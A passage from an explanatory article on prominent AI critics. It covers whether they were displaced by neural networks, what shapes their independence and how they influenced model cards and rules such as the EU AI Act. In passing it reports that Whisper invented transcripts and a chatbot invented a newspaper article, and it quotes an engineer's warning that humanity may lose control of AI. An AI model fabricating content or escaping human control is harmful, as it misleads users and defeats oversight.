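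The respondents were skeptical about scale but also took risk seriously. Given a choice, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. Russell, who holds both attitudes, has called the heavy investment in scaling without a deeper understanding of the systems "misplaced", according to HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI*.

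### Does losing to neural networks make a better critic?

None of the five public critics is a clear case of a displaced expert.

| Critic | Earlier work | Does "displaced" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender | Software that helps linguists write detailed grammars by hand | Partly. Neural networks now do most language analysis, but statistical methods had already taken over much of it. |
| Chomsky | Theories of the rules behind human language | No. He is an allied critic who was explaining the mind, not building products. |
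| Marcus | Studies of how children learn language, and proposals for hybrid AI | No. He is an allied critic, though he also founded AI companies and led Uber's AI laboratory. |
| Russell | Reasoning with probability and logic | Partly. Neural networks drew attention and money away from these methods but did not replace them everywhere. |
| Hofstadter | Small programs that model analogy-making | Hardly. The programs were models of thought and never the leading method for a practical task. |

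Researchers whose methods neural networks did replace have mostly kept a lower profile. Koehn, for example, later wrote a textbook on neural translation.

Koehn is also the best evidence that being displaced can help an expert notice a new system's flaws. He knew how phrase-based systems failed, so he noticed that neural systems failed differently, and he could test the difference. But close experience with a system seems to matter more than having been displaced by it, since neural network researchers discovered adversarial examples and Whisper's own developers reported its invented transcripts.

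A critic's independence depends more on who pays them. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over a critical paper. Matuschak recounts in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* that Hinton left the company in 2023 to speak openly about the risks. Neither case involved displacement. Public critics also have interests, since alarming or scornful claims help sell books and fill lecture halls.

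Not everyone alarmed about AI had seen their own approach displaced by it. Hinton and Bengio helped create the neural network methods that prevailed, and they were the first two signers of a May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign. The researchers who succeeded with neural networks therefore do not share a single view of the dangers either.

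One pattern still fits the suspicion about the critics' motives. Bender, Chomsky and Marcus held theories implying that neural networks would fall short, and they mainly argue that the networks do. Hinton and Bengio, who had always expected the networks to succeed, warn about what success may bring. Wounded pride could explain this pattern, but so could honest belief in a theory, and five or six famous people are too few to show which explanation is right.

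A better sign is whether critics change their minds when the evidence changes. Hofstadter did, although this weakened his theory somewhat. Bengio said in April 2023 that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. Marcus has conceded particular points but kept his main conclusion. A critic's stake is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true, for example whether a chatbot invented a newspaper article.

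### What laws and standards took up

The critics' clearest influence is on documentation. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called for similar records of training data. OpenAI credited model cards as an inspiration for the long safety document it published with GPT-4 in 2023, and such documents are now routine for new models.

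The evidence that these critics influenced legislation is weaker. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues asked for rules that would make developers disclose their training data. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Many other groups wanted the same thing, so the similarity does not show that lawmakers got the idea from these critics.

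The United States has not adopted the mandatory federal review that Marcus asked for in 2023. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an agreement in late September 2026 that sets out voluntary steps and largely lets the companies police themselves. Marcus objected to self-regulation in an interview that month (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

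On October 5, the day Fox Business reported Marcus's warning about deaths, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the New York City Council for more oversight. One of them, the engineer Jacob Coxon, said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. Coxon fears AI systems far more capable than Marcus believes them to be, but both want governments to stop relying on the companies' promises.
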